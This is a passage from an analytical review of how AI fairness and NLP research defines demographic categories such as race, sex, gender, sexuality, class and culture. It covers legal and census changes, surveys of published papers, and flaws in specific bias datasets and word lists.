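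So the definition of the group depends on the list of facts and the cut-off, and somebody still has to choose both. One advantage over a census form is that the method adapts to the place. In another city, the largest difference might be national origin, and the method would group people by that instead.

A second version uses social networks instead of neighbourhoods. It adds together the facts about the two people in each connected pair, then again looks for the combination of facts that varies most. If friends tend to share a trait, then in most pairs both people or neither will have it, so the totals for that trait vary more and the analysis gives it more weight.

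Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested either version. They acknowledge that the inferred groups might not match any recognisable racial category. They would check this by collecting racial labels and comparing them with the groups, so testing the label-free method would still require labels. If the program found a segregated group that nobody had named, they would count that as a discovery.

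Hanna and colleagues agree with much of the criticism but reject the proposal to infer groups from housing data. They argue that people, including landlords, sort one another by race whether or not a program does, and they do it without statistically inferred groups. Groups inferred from housing may also mean little in a study of courts or hiring. And people will probably interpret "race-like" groups as races, much as customers of ancestry-testing companies do with their results despite geneticists' warnings. The first objection seems decisive for studies of discrimination by people who act on what they see. It matters less to a city that wants to divide school funding fairly between segregated districts, because the inferred groups could be exactly what it needs.

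### The case for familiar categories

If people sort one another into familiar races and genders, a researcher might reasonably use those categories without theorizing them. The case for this is stronger than critics of crude categories usually acknowledge.

One argument for familiar categories is that the law names them. US federal employment law forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, so an American employer that wants to know whether its hiring software is lawful has to compare applicants by those categories. An audit that used subtler groups would not address that legal question. Some papers on bias in language technology justify their categories in this way.

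Shared categories also let people compare results. The federal government has a common standard for racial data, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, so that agencies can compare their figures. Federal contractors used the same categories to check their own hiring for discrimination, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024). Researchers can combine audits that use the same categories into one analysis, but they mostly cannot do so when each audit uses its own scheme, however carefully theorised.

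People who discriminate also act on everyday perceptions. Keyes and others give good reasons to think that the folk model of gender is false, but a recruiter may still believe it. The model can then accurately describe how the recruiter sorts applicants, even if it is wrong about gender. If the recruiter puts every applicant into one of two categories, a study of the recruiter's decisions needs those two categories, and so does a study of software trained on those decisions.

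Finer categories also make estimates less precise. If a system wrongly flags 20% of a group and the researcher has 500 people from it, the standard error of that estimate is 1.8 percentage points. With 20 people it is 8.9 points, too large to tell a 20% rate from a 30% one. In a comparison of five ways of measuring race, Howell and Emerson found that a familiar one, self-identification with five options, explained more of the inequality in American income, housing and health than the others did. Familiar categories also have political uses. Hobbs notes that some Black feminist scholars defend identity categories because people who share a disadvantage can organise around them.

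None of this is a reason to leave the definition out. Each argument supplies one, and it fits in a sentence:

- "Race is the applicant's answer to the employer's form, which uses the 1997 federal categories, because we are testing for compliance with employment law."
- "We use the same two gender categories as the earlier benchmark so that readers can compare the scores."
- "Gender is what recruiters inferred from the first name, because our claim concerns recruiters' decisions."

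Stating what a category means also shows that the arguments for it can favour different variables. An employer's form records what applicants say about themselves, whereas a recruiter reacts to a name or a face, and the benchmark may have used neither. A paper that cites the law, earlier work and everyday perception to support a single column has to show that all of them support using that column.

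### Official racial categories change

A researcher who appeals to the law also has to say which law and from what year. In 1922 the US Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". The next year it held that Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, was not white as ordinary people understood the word, although many writers on race then classed Indians as Caucasian. The Court had relied on a supposedly scientific category in the first case and an everyday one in the second.

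Modern courts have not settled the matter either. Lawyers often argue that a rule which never mentions race discriminates through a proxy, a variable closely tied to race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, finds that courts have accepted ancestry and geographic location as proxies for race, but not pending criminal charges or hairstyles that people strongly associate with one race. It concludes that no formal property makes a variable a racial proxy, and that judges rely on their own common sense about race. These decisions therefore give little guidance to a programmer told to remove "all racial proxies" from a dataset.

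The census has changed even more often. Every count since 1790 has included a question on race, and no two decades have used quite the same one (Jensen and Jones, *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity of the United States*). Under the categories Benthall and Haynes list, a census taker might have recorded someone with one Black grandparent as "quadroon" in 1890, "Negro" in 1900, "mulatto" in 1910 and 1920, and "Negro" again in 1930. From 1960 people could choose their own race, and from 2000 they could choose more than one.

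The classification of "Hispanic" has changed in the same way. Hanna and colleagues write that the 1977 version of Directive No. 15 listed Hispanics among five groups, alongside non-Hispanic Black and white people. The 1997 revision made Hispanic origin an ethnicity, separate from race. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the standard, moved it back into a single question on "race and/or ethnicity". The sheriff's records behind the COMPAS dispute treat Hispanic as a race, so they resemble the 1977 scheme more closely than the 1997 one, which was in force when ProPublica used them.

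The 2024 revision added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, whom the 1997 standards classify as white. Its single question on race and ethnicity was meant mainly for the many Latinos who had been answering "Some other race", though some researchers feared that it would make the figures for people who are both Black and Latino less accurate.

This revision is still formally in force, but the government has been retreating from it. OMB (2025) confirmed in September 2025 that the revision remained in effect, but moved the deadline for agencies to comply from March to September 2029. In March 2026, OMB (2026) gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans. A White House official had already said publicly that the administration might not use the changes (Alabama Public Radio, 2025). The Census Bureau had planned to adopt them in the 2027 round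 of the American Community Survey, its largest survey, but went back to the 1997 standards in May 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). However, some other agencies have already changed their forms, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

American agencies are therefore using two official schemes at once, so if a paper specifies only "federal categories", readers can't tell whether an Egyptian American counts as white. Naming the new category would not settle who belongs to it either. In *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, Meguerditchian and colleagues (2026) estimate that the group included between 3.1 and 5.2 million people in 2024, depending on how they counted ancestry, race and language.

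In September 2026 the administration went further and proposed to stop asking about race in the 2030 census. The proposed rule, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), calls for a "colorblind" count and lists race among "immaterial personal characteristics". Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026) points out that the American Community Survey could still include a question about race, but that survey is not meant to count the population.

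Some supporters of the retreat make an argument that somewhat resembles the worry about reification. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, calls the 2024 standards "a more elaborate apparatus for classifying citizens by race" and accuses the government of race essentialism. Benthall and Haynes would agree that official categories help perpetuate race, but not that a government can end racial inequality by ceasing to record it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that eliminating these data would leave health officials with less information.

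### Legal definitions of sex

Official definitions of sex have also changed quickly. On 20 January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14168 told federal agencies to define sex as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female", which a person has from conception, and to stop asking for gender identity on their forms. The order did not overturn the Supreme Court's 2020 decision that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. How an agency defines sex and what counts as sex discrimination are therefore separate questions under American law, so a fairness study that cites "the legal definition" could mean either.

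British courts have changed their reading of "sex" in the Equality Act 2010, although the Act's wording stayed the same. The Act protects people from discrimination because of sex. In 2023 a Scottish appeal court ruled that a transgender woman with a gender recognition certificate, the document that changes a person's legal sex, counted as a woman under the Act. On 16 April 2025 the UK Supreme Court reversed that decision in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers*, holding that "sex" in the Act means biological sex, by which it meant a person's sex at birth.

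The Supreme Court also said that a transgender woman can still bring a claim for sex discrimination under the Act if someone treats her worse because they perceive her as a woman. If an auditor of a British recruiter used the Act's definition and grouped applicants by sex at birth, the audit would count her among the men even though the recruiter had treated her as a woman. To detect this discrimination, the auditor would also need data on perceived sex.

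People who disagree about gender can still agree on the need for explicit definitions. In her review for the British government, published a month before the ruling, Sullivan complained that questions combining sex and gender identity had deprived researchers of usable data on sex. Devinney and colleagues, who hold a very different view of gender, criticise papers for conflating sex characteristics, social gender and the gender of words. They and Sullivan would write different survey questions, but none of them could use a column headed "gender" that might record either sex or gender identity.

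### Auditing without fixed groups

Since official and everyday categories are both unstable, some writers would rather depend on them less. Hobbs reports an argument from queer theory by Nishant Shah (2023) that AI systems need fixed, mutually exclusive categories and so treat queer people as "dirty data" to discard. One paper in Hobbs's survey did roughly this when it excluded "queer" as an outlier because the word fell under both gender and sexual orientation. Shah wants researchers to rely less on the most prevalent categories and give more weight to the collective, which he calls "queering the node". As Hobbs presents it, this is more a direction for research than a procedure an auditor could follow.

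A technical method from Attanasio and colleagues (2022), which Hobbs also recommends, is much more specific. Hate speech classifiers often react to a single word such as "gay" and ignore the rest of the sentence. The usual repair needs a list of identity words, and it can fail for any group that the list leaves out. Attanasio and colleagues work instead with attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a language model draws on each word j in a sentence when it processes word i. For each word they calculate the entropy of its weights:

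H(i) = −Σ a(i,j) × log a(i,j)

A word's entropy is 0 if it draws only on itself, and log 4, or about 1.39, if it draws equally on four words. Training penalises low entropy, which pushes the classifier to use each word's context. This method doesn't require a list of the words that name groups.

This method doesn't use the list to repair the classifier, but the evaluation still relies on it. To find out whether the classifier had become fairer, Attanasio and colleagues had to measure its errors on sentences that mention particular groups. Hobbs, who is sympathetic to Shah, likewise says researchers should not discard identity categories completely.

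An audit that doesn't use groups can't compare error rates between them. The invented reoffending classifier has an overall false positive rate of 26.6%, with rates ranging from 15% for white people to 40% for Black people. A classifier with a 26.6% false positive rate for every group would have the same overall rate, so a court couldn't tell the two apart from that figure alone.

Companies often have no data on people's race, so they must either guess it or leave disparities unmeasured. In *Imperfect Inferences*, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem using data from Uber users who had reported their own race and agreed to share it. Some advocates want companies to infer race to detect discrimination. Sceptics reply that the guesses are inaccurate, that the categories are doubtful, and that the results may encourage small adjustments to an algorithm when more radical change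 is needed.

Researchers can sometimes find a serious fault in a system without assigning anyone to a social category. Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 places in the United States that used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. That is a good reason to distrust the predictions, and researchers could find it without labeling any resident by race. But to find out whether the software sent officers mostly to Black residents' streets, someone would have to decide which residents were Black.

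## Surveys of how published papers define gender, sexuality and race

Several teams have surveyed many published papers to try to learn how often researchers say who counts as Black, gay or a woman in their studies. They collect papers with a fixed search, give each one a set of labels, called codes, and count the codes. Most of these surveys cover natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI research that deals with human language.

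### Gender and sexuality

Devinney and colleagues read 176 papers on gender bias in two rounds. In the summer of 2020, they took 115 papers from the bibliography of Blodgett and colleagues' survey of the word "bias" and 11 from another paper's bibliography, choosing those in which gender was the main subject or the running example. In September 2021, they searched three databases for work from 2020 and 2021, found 85 suitable papers and drew 50 of them at random.

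Hobbs adapted the method to sexuality in early 2025. A search of the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing papers, returned 71 results, but only five dealt with sexuality bias in language technology. The ACL Anthology, the main archive for NLP, supplied another 60. Ten of these 65 papers did not fit, which left 55.

In both surveys, an underspecified paper at least implies a definition, while an undefined one does not.

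| Papers | Some explicit definition | Underspecified | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, first round (126) | 57 (45%) | 62 (49%) | 7 (6%) |
| Gender, second round (50) | 24 (48%) | 24 (48%) | 2 (4%) |
| Sexuality (55) | 14 (25%) | 38 (69%) | 3 (5%) |

Across both rounds, 95 of the 176 papers on gender (54%) did not define it. The bar for a definition was low, since Devinney and colleagues say that many of the other papers in the first round discussed gender only shallowly and without citations. The second round was a random sample from 85 papers, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, so the fall from 49% to 48% is not evidence of improvement.

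Papers on sexuality did worse. One possible reason is that most of them tested for several kinds of bias, and sexuality was not their main subject. In the first gender round, by contrast, 61% of the papers were specifically about gender bias. A paper that covers nine demographic groups has less room to discuss each one.

Devinney and colleagues also recorded what model of gender each paper used, whether or not the paper stated it. In the first round, 118 of 126 papers considered only men and women. Seven others were coded as undefined, so they could not also be coded as binary. The remaining paper, Cao and Daumé's study of coreference, used a wider model.

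In the second round, 41 of 50 papers treated gender as binary. Devinney and colleagues describe the other nine as inclusive, but two papers left gender undefined, so the right number is probably seven, which matches the number they coded as trans-inclusive. The increase from one paper in 126 to seven in 50 is still a real change if the two samples are comparable. They may not be, because the first came from a curated bibliography and the second from a keyword search.

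More than half of the inclusive papers in the second round had trouble putting their model into practice, for instance because their data included few nonbinary people. The share of papers that acknowledged that gender is not binary but used a binary method anyway rose from about a fifth to about a third. The acknowledgement was usually a sentence or two in the limitations section or a footnote.

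Some authors explained why they kept to two genders. One paper says "we follow the literature and address only binary gender", and another assumes two genders so that its results will be compatible with existing datasets. Both rely on the argument that shared categories let people compare results. This is reasonable for any single paper, but if every new dataset copies the last one, researchers never get the data they need to treat gender differently.

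Across both rounds, 159 of the 176 papers (90%) treated gender as binary. Hafner and colleagues write that over 93% of the 176 did, but that is the share in the first round.

*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a larger review with a similar finding, covers 304 papers available before June 2021, from the ACL Anthology, two machine learning and fairness conferences and the papers' own citations. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), a thesis that includes the review, summarises it as finding that most studies treat gender as binary.

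Sexuality papers were less likely to reduce their category to two values. Hobbs found that 27 of the 55 considered more than three sexual identities. Six considered only homosexuality and heterosexuality, four considered only homosexuality, and three considered homosexuality, heterosexuality and bisexuality. Hobbs reports that 10 papers, "or 23.6%", considered no identities other than homosexuality and heterosexuality, but 10 of 55 is 18.2%. The count seems right, since six and four make ten. The percentage may include the three papers that also considered bisexuality, since 13 of 55 is 23.6%.

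Few papers looked at people who belong to several categories at once. Of the 55 papers Hobbs surveyed, 48 had no such intersectional analysis. A typical paper might test for bias against lesbians and for bias against Black people, but not for bias against Black lesbians. Devinney and colleagues found a similar pattern in papers on gender, where the few exceptions mostly combined gender with race in the United States.

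### Papers usually state a proxy but not a concept

These numbers don't show that most papers are impossible to reproduce. In Devinney and colleagues' survey, only 13 of the 176 papers either failed to specify a proxy for gender or did not use one. The rest relied on pronouns, lists or pairs of gendered words, first names, annotators' labels and similar data. Forty of the 55 papers Hobbs surveyed used a list of identity words, and Hobbs counted a proxy only if the authors stated it.

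Anyone who has the list can repeat the sorting, but Hobbs thinks a list is insufficient unless the paper explains why it includes some identities and leaves out others. That standard is right for claims about bias against gay people but too strict for claims about how a classifier reacts to a word. The surveys don't separate the two, so their counts don't show how many of the underspecified papers needed a fuller definition.

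The surveys also do not measure whether leaving out a definition made any result wrong. That would require rerunning the studies with a different definition and seeing which conclusions changed.

### Race

Papers on race more often leave out the rule itself. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers from the first three years (2018 to 2020) of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in computing. Each paper mentioned race and had an abstract that used words such as "fair", "bias" or "parity". The sample excluded irrelevant papers and five extended abstracts.

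Of these, 24 mentioned race only as an example or discussed it without using racial categories. Another 12 used abstract groups, such as a "group A" that whoever applies the algorithm can fill in later. The remaining 24 used specific racial categories, with 14 different schemes among them.

The most common scheme, used in 11 papers, was to compare Black people with white people. Three papers compared white people with everyone else, two compared Black people with everyone else, and two used skin tone. Eight papers used more than two racial categories, but between them they had nine different sets. All nine sets included Black and white people, seven included Hispanic people and five included Asian people.

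Four papers changed category schemes partway through. One reported some results for seven categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Mixed, White, Other and Unknown), some for five and some for only Black and white people. It did not explain whether "Other" in the five-category version included the Asian and Hispanic people. Only one of the four papers explained why it used several schemes, saying that some groups were too small to analyse separately.

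No paper used the exact categories of the US census. Readers could seldom have used official categories to compare this conference's papers, even those on the same subject from the same three years.

Only three of the 24 papers said how they classified multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" category, one counted them as "other" and one excluded them. In the remaining 21 papers, a person with a Black parent and a white parent could have counted as Black, white, both or neither. Some researchers may not have known which, if their data came from forms with one box per person, but they could have reported that.

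The papers also described race in different terms. Abdu and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 papers called racial groups legally protected, 17 called them minorities, and 17 called race a "sensitive" attribute. The term "sensitive" comes from privacy research, where it describes information that a person would not want disclosed, but fairness papers rarely say what makes race sensitive. Only four papers treated race as a matter of personal identity, although many official forms record race by asking people to identify their own.

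### Five kinds of justification

Abdu and colleagues also checked whether papers gave a reason for their choice of racial categories. They found that 13 of the 60 papers did, including nine of the 24 that used specific categories. The reasons fall into five kinds, and some papers gave more than one.

| Kind of justification | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual relevance | 5 | The categories reflect racial divisions in the United States |
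| Data availability | 4 | A city attorney's office recorded race and ethnicity in a single field |
| Technical factors | 4 | The algorithm can handle only two groups |
| Prior scientific work | 4 | Dermatologists use the same scale of skin types |
| Epistemic concerns, such as reliability and precision | 3 | Different people sort the same users in the same way |

In a well-known 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies faces, and gave three of these reasons for grouping the faces by skin type instead of race. They noted that dermatologists treat the study's six-point scale as a standard, and that default camera settings suit lighter skin. They also argued that racial labels are unstable and less visually precise than skin type.

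The camera settings are the best of the three reasons because they explain why this category matters for this software. Dermatologists use their well-established scale to judge the risk of skin cancer, and it could be excellent for that but poor for auditing cameras. A later paper in the sample used skin colour as a stand-in for race partly because earlier work had done so. Citing earlier work justifies a choice only if that work had a good reason for it and the reason also applies to the new study.

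Data availability and technical limits explain why a researcher used a certain column, but they don't show that the column suits the claim. One paper had no data on race or any other sensitive attribute, so it used the first two-valued variable in the dataset as a substitute. That is harmless when demonstrating that an algorithm runs as designed, but the results are not evidence about racial discrimination. Statistical limits are a better reason. If a dataset includes only nine people from some group, merging them with others may be the only way to report anything about them, and this is acceptable if the paper says which groups it merged.

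Abdu and colleagues want every justification to address contextual relevance, which only five papers did. They read only the main text of each paper, so they would have missed any reasons given in supplementary files. They also say their findings may not hold outside their sample. Still, one might expect researchers at a fairness conference to take more care over race than most computer scientists do. Abdu and colleagues cite similar complaints about biomedicine and computer vision, so fairness research may not be unusual in this respect.

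### How much depends on who reads the papers

Hobbs worked alone, and in Abdu's team the first author did all the coding. Devinney and colleagues were a team of three, but they don't report how often two readers agreed in their description of the method. Agreement matters because whether a paper is "underspecified" is a matter of judgment. For example, if a paper said in passing that gender is "a social construct" and then counted pronouns, two careful readers could disagree about whether it had defined gender.

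A newer survey, *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did check whether its readers agreed. It reviewed 86 papers from the ACL Anthology about language technology and LGBTQIA+ people. One person read each paper, and a second person also read 11 of them, chosen at random. The readers agreed completely on which languages a paper covered. They agreed about 90% of the time (ten of the 11 papers) on whether a paper involved the people it was about and whether it used intersectional analysis.

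Agreement of 90% can be less impressive than it sounds. If nearly every paper lacks intersectional analysis, two readers who assign codes at random in the right proportions will agree most of the time. Weber and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

Here p(o) is the share of papers on which the readers agreed, and p(e) is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.79 for involving the people concerned and 0.62 for intersectional analysis. Kappa would be 0.62 if one reader found intersectional analysis in one of the eleven papers and the other found it in that paper and one more. Chance agreement would then be (1 × 2 + 10 × 9) / 121, or 0.76. If the second reader had also found it in a third paper, kappa would have fallen to about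 0.42. Eleven papers are too few to show how reliable the codes are.

Weber and colleagues did not code definitions either, so even the survey that tested its readers provides no evidence about whether a second person would agree that a paper was underspecified.

The codes also reflect what the coders believe. Devinney and colleagues say that Butler's theory of performativity guides their discussion, and they treat a binary model of gender as a failing. If a paper defined its category as sex recorded at birth, with two values, and explained why, they would code it as having an explicit definition but also as binary. Sullivan, who wrote the British review, would probably see that paper as a model of good practice. The count of 159 binary papers out of 176 can be accurate whether or not those papers were wrong to use a binary model.

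Some codes contain a more explicit judgment. One of Hobbs's codes is for papers with sexual identities "suspiciously placed under gender category". The code for underspecified papers is more neutral because it doesn't assume a particular view of what the category is.

The surveys are also not independent of one another. Most of the papers in Devinney and colleagues' first round came from Blodgett and colleagues' bibliography, and Devinney and Hobbs are both co-authors of *Queer NLP*. Adding the totals together would wrongly treat each survey as a new sample of papers read by new reviewers.

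### Whether practice has changed since the early samples

The FAccT papers date from 2020 or earlier and the gender papers from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT drew many more researchers to the subject. Ghosh and Wilson (2025) covered a longer period in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*. They searched for papers on bias published since 2014 in the ACL Anthology and at FAccT, NeurIPS and AAAI. For NeurIPS and AAAI, they looked only at the first 250 Google Scholar results each. They screened 727 abstracts and read 189 papers.

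Of these, 151 dealt with gender bias, and 138 of the 151 (91%) considered only two genders, almost the same share as in Devinney and colleagues' survey. But 114 of the 138 listed this as a limitation, usually citing a lack of suitable datasets. Three-quarters of all the gender papers therefore used only two genders while acknowledging that this was inadequate, compared with about a third in Devinney and colleagues' second round. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two surveys chose their papers differently and Ghosh and Wilson's figure covers ten years at once. Papers do seem to have become more likely to acknowledge the limitation, but no less likely to use only two genders.

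Ghosh and Wilson recorded whether papers defined "bias", not whether they defined gender or race. They reported that 155 of the 189 papers (82%) did not define bias. This figure depends heavily on what counts as a definition. Sixty-one of the 155 gave examples of bias instead, while the other 94 gave only a mathematical measure, such as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of images. Ghosh and Wilson don't count a formula as a definition because it does not explain what is wrong with a high score. If formulas were counted, 128 papers (68%) would have definitions.

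They also suggest that the problem has persisted despite Blodgett and colleagues' widely cited 2020 appeal for clearer definitions. They found only three papers that explicitly cited the appeal when defining bias. Their abstract says 94 of the 155 papers appeared in the past five years, but their introduction gives 74 of 136, so the number of recent papers is unclear.

*Queer NLP* is more recent and includes 19 papers from a 2025 conference. Weber and colleagues report that every paper specifically about queerness relied on a list of sexual and gender identities. This is surprising because they left out papers that mentioned queer people only in passing or applied gender inclusivity only to men and women, which should have made their sample unusually thoughtful. The March 2026 version still contains drafting notes, including a reminder to rewrite the description of the search, so its numbers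 may change.

Some recent papers do define their terms well. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tests which gender language models attribute to an imaginary child who wrote a piece of text. It defines gender as the socially constructed category that the model assigns to the writer based on stereotypical cues, and states that it makes no claims about biological sex. It also explains why it uses "girl" and "boy" instead of "female" and "male". The paper follows the 2016 Sex and Gender Equity in Research reporting guidelines. Neither this one paper nor the older surveys can show whether the field has improved.

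### Class, culture and disability

Researchers have paid much less attention to social class. Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024), in *Impoverished Language Technology*, searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology for terms such as "social class", "caste" and "income". They found 78 papers, but most mentioned class only in passing. After excluding those, they report 20 papers in one part of the text and 21 in another, and their table lists 21.

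These papers measured class in different ways. Nine used income, five used education, and one judged people's status by the prices of the restaurants they reviewed. Some measured individuals, while others gave everyone in a county or country the same value. A rich person in a poor country could therefore count as low-status in one study and high-status in another.

Class may be harder to record than gender or race. Cercas Curry and colleagues say measuring it accurately takes at least four questions, some of them intrusive, whereas studies usually record gender and race with one question each. They cite a British survey of more than 160,000 people that found seven classes, from an elite to a "precariat" with little money or security. None of the NLP papers they reviewed used more than three classes. Their search covered only one archive, and they acknowledge that their account of class is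 mainly Western.

Definitions of culture are missing even more often. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers from 2020 to 2024 on how language models handle culture and found that none explicitly defined it. They seem to mean that none gave a definition precise enough to use, because they also say that some papers defined culture very generally, for example as a group's way of life. Most papers used a proxy instead, with 37 using geographical region, 35 using language and 17 using both.

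Adilazuarda and colleagues are more forgiving than Hobbs. They doubt that anyone can write a single practical definition of culture, and call it "wholly sensible" to study something concrete, such as food or religious customs. They mainly want authors to say which part of culture their dataset represents. This would solve much of the problem, because a paper that tests a model on Indonesian dishes doesn't need a theory of culture as long as it doesn't claim to measure how well the model understands Indonesians.

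Authors often know that their proxies are crude. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) examines the limitations sections of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Nationality was a proxy in 36% of them, and in about 37% the authors criticised their own choice of proxy, often because it hid differences within a group. As with binary gender, they used the proxy first and criticised it at the end of the paper.

Later work still reports problems with definitions. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed 20 papers from 2025 and concluded that they fail to define bias accurately. However, according to Bhandari's own summaries, most of the papers define it in some way, often as a gap in performance between Western and other material. Bhandari chose papers for their relevance until there were enough to analyse, and did not code definitions of culture. *Cultural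 Authenticity* (2026) still described the definitions of culture in NLP as broad and often inconsistent.

Disability seems to lack a comparable survey, although its definition is at least as contested. *Definition drives design* (2022) contrasts two models. In the medical model, disability is an attribute of a person, usually caused by a health condition, so a researcher can record it as a diagnosis. In the social model, disability arises from the interaction between a person and their surroundings. The models differ, for example, on someone who stutters and uses a voice assistant that keeps cutting them off. Under the medical model, this person belongs to the disabled group before the test begins, and the researcher can compare error rates as usual. Under the social model, the assistant is part of what disables them, so the researcher can't fully define the group without looking at the system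 under test.

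## Close readings of datasets and benchmarks

Surveys can count missing definitions, but seeing what harm one can do requires reading through a dataset, picking out an odd item or label, and working out what its makers assumed and how it would affect a score. Critics choose examples because they are faulty, so the examples show how faults arise but not how common they are. Critics can also easily blame a missing definition for a mistake that ordinary proofreading would have caught.

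### Misplaced and missing words for sexuality

Elsafoury (2023), in *Thesis Distillation*, measured how closely language software associates groups of people with swear words. The software in question was a set of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words people use in similar ways get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

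cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Elsafoury's score uses the cosines between swear words and words that name a group. The words for marginalised sexual orientations include "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "transgender". The contrasting list has only two words, one for heterosexual people and one for cisgender people. Gender has its own row in the same table, with words such as "woman" and "man". The unstated assumption is that gender has two values and that anyone who complicates this belongs under sexuality. A transgender woman attracted only to men would then count as having a marginalised sexual orientation, although she is heterosexual.

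How much this matters depends on the claim. Elsafoury reported scores for women, LGBTQ people and non-white people, and the LGBTQ score was the highest of the three in seven of 15 embeddings. "LGBTQ" includes transgender people, so the label fits that result. But anyone who cited it as evidence about sexual orientation could not tell whether the swear words were close to "gay" or to "transgender". Defining sexual orientation by whom a person is attracted to would have shown that "transgender" does not belong under it. Hobbs also found the reverse error in a paper that put "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "asexual" under gender identity.

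"Queer" is harder to place because it can describe someone's gender or their sexuality. In *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023) built 325 English sentences from 118 descriptions of people, such as "teenage" or "Sikh", and had linguists translate them into 50 languages. They sorted the descriptions into "axes" such as age and religion, and gave "queer" its own row under both gender and sexual orientation. As mentioned earlier, they excluded the word as an outlier, but apparently only from an analysis, since it remains in the dataset. Any result for sexual orientation in that analysis leaves out people who call themselves queer because they don't want a narrower label.

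Costa-jussà and colleagues needed a rule for words that fit two categories, such as counting the word once under each. A definition of sexuality would not have solved the problem, since "queer" belongs under both headings on any sensible definition. They disclosed that they excluded the word, and its absence probably matters less than how few words some axes contain. Translation quality was highest for nationality, which had two descriptions ("Dominican" and "Salvadoran"), and lowest for culture, which had three.

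Some tests leave out heterosexuality instead. Hobbs describes a 2020 paper by Jiang and Vosoughi that compared toxicity scores for words naming different groups. It included words for black and white people and for men and women, but its words for sexualities included none for heterosexual people. The omission makes sense only if heterosexuality is the neutral background. Suppose a classifier gives "I am gay" a toxicity score of 60%. If "I am heterosexual" scores 5%, the classifier seems to react to gay people in particular, but if it scores 55%, it may react to any mention of sexuality. A test without the second sentence can't separate these explanations. Listing the categories with a reason for each would probably have revealed the gap, although the added sentence would have the reliability problem described earlier.

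At least three papers in Hobbs's survey use HurtLex, a list of hurtful words that treats homosexuality as a component of hate speech. Such a list needs to include anti-gay slurs, but a program that matches text against it may also count "my brother is gay" as hurtful. A language model that mentions gay people more often would then look more hateful, and its developers could improve its score by training it to avoid the subject.

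The list could distort other results too. Elsafoury tested how well five embeddings sorted the offensive terms in HurtLex. Those trained on social media, including 4chan and Urban Dictionary, did better than those trained on Wikipedia and news. An embedding that had learned to treat "gay" as an insult might have scored higher for it. The missing definition is of "hurtful", because someone has to decide whether a word does harm by itself or only in some uses. Testing the list on a few dozen harmless sentences would also have revealed the problem, without any theory of sexuality.

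### Word lists that tie gender to the body

Devinney and colleagues found that several papers measure gender in word embeddings with the same two lists of words "associated with gender by definition". The lists include "uterus", "penis", "testosterone" and "ovarian cancer". Whoever writes such a list also decides which associations count as bias. Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, describes a well-known method from 2016 called DeBias, which works roughly like this:

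1. Find the direction in the embedding that separates feminine words from masculine ones.
2. Sort words into those with a gendered meaning, such as "gal" and "guy", and those that should be neutral, such as "programmer".
3. Move the neutral words so that they have almost no component in the gender direction.
4. Adjust each gendered pair so that both words are equally far from every neutral word.

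A researcher who considers "uterus" feminine by definition will leave its association with "she" alone, while one who considers it an ordinary word for an organ will want to remove that association. The list therefore builds the folk model of gender into the measurement. The list is odd even on that model, because a woman who has had a hysterectomy is still a woman on everyone's definition. A researcher who shares Byrne's view could reasonably keep the anatomical words and say that the study measures associations with sex. Stating a definition would not have required anyone to change the list, but readers would have known what the scores measured.

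The same applies to an analogy that one paper labeled "gender appropriate": "she" is to "ovarian cancer" as "he" is to "prostate cancer". This is sensible as a statistical pattern, since most people with ovarian cancer go by "she". But calling it appropriate also implies that it is correct, so nobody who relies on the label will look for errors there. Software that turned medical notes into letters could then call a transgender man with ovarian cancer "she". Devinney and colleagues add that ovaries and prostates are not equivalent organs. A biologist who recognises only two sexes would agree, and would pair ovaries with testicles.

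Three other papers called sentences such as "he gave birth" meaningless, nonsensical or biologically inaccurate. Researchers create such sentences when they swap "he" and "she" in training text so that a model sees both equally often. If they remove these sentences, the model learns nothing about men who give birth, and software that identifies whom a pronoun refers to may fail on a news story about one of them.

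This label is wrong on almost any view of gender. The sentence is rare, but even someone who believes that only females can give birth can understand it and apply it to a transgender man who goes by "he". Separating pronouns from bodies, as Cao and Daumé do, would have prevented the mistake. Ordinary checking might have missed it, because a second reader with the same assumption would have approved the label.

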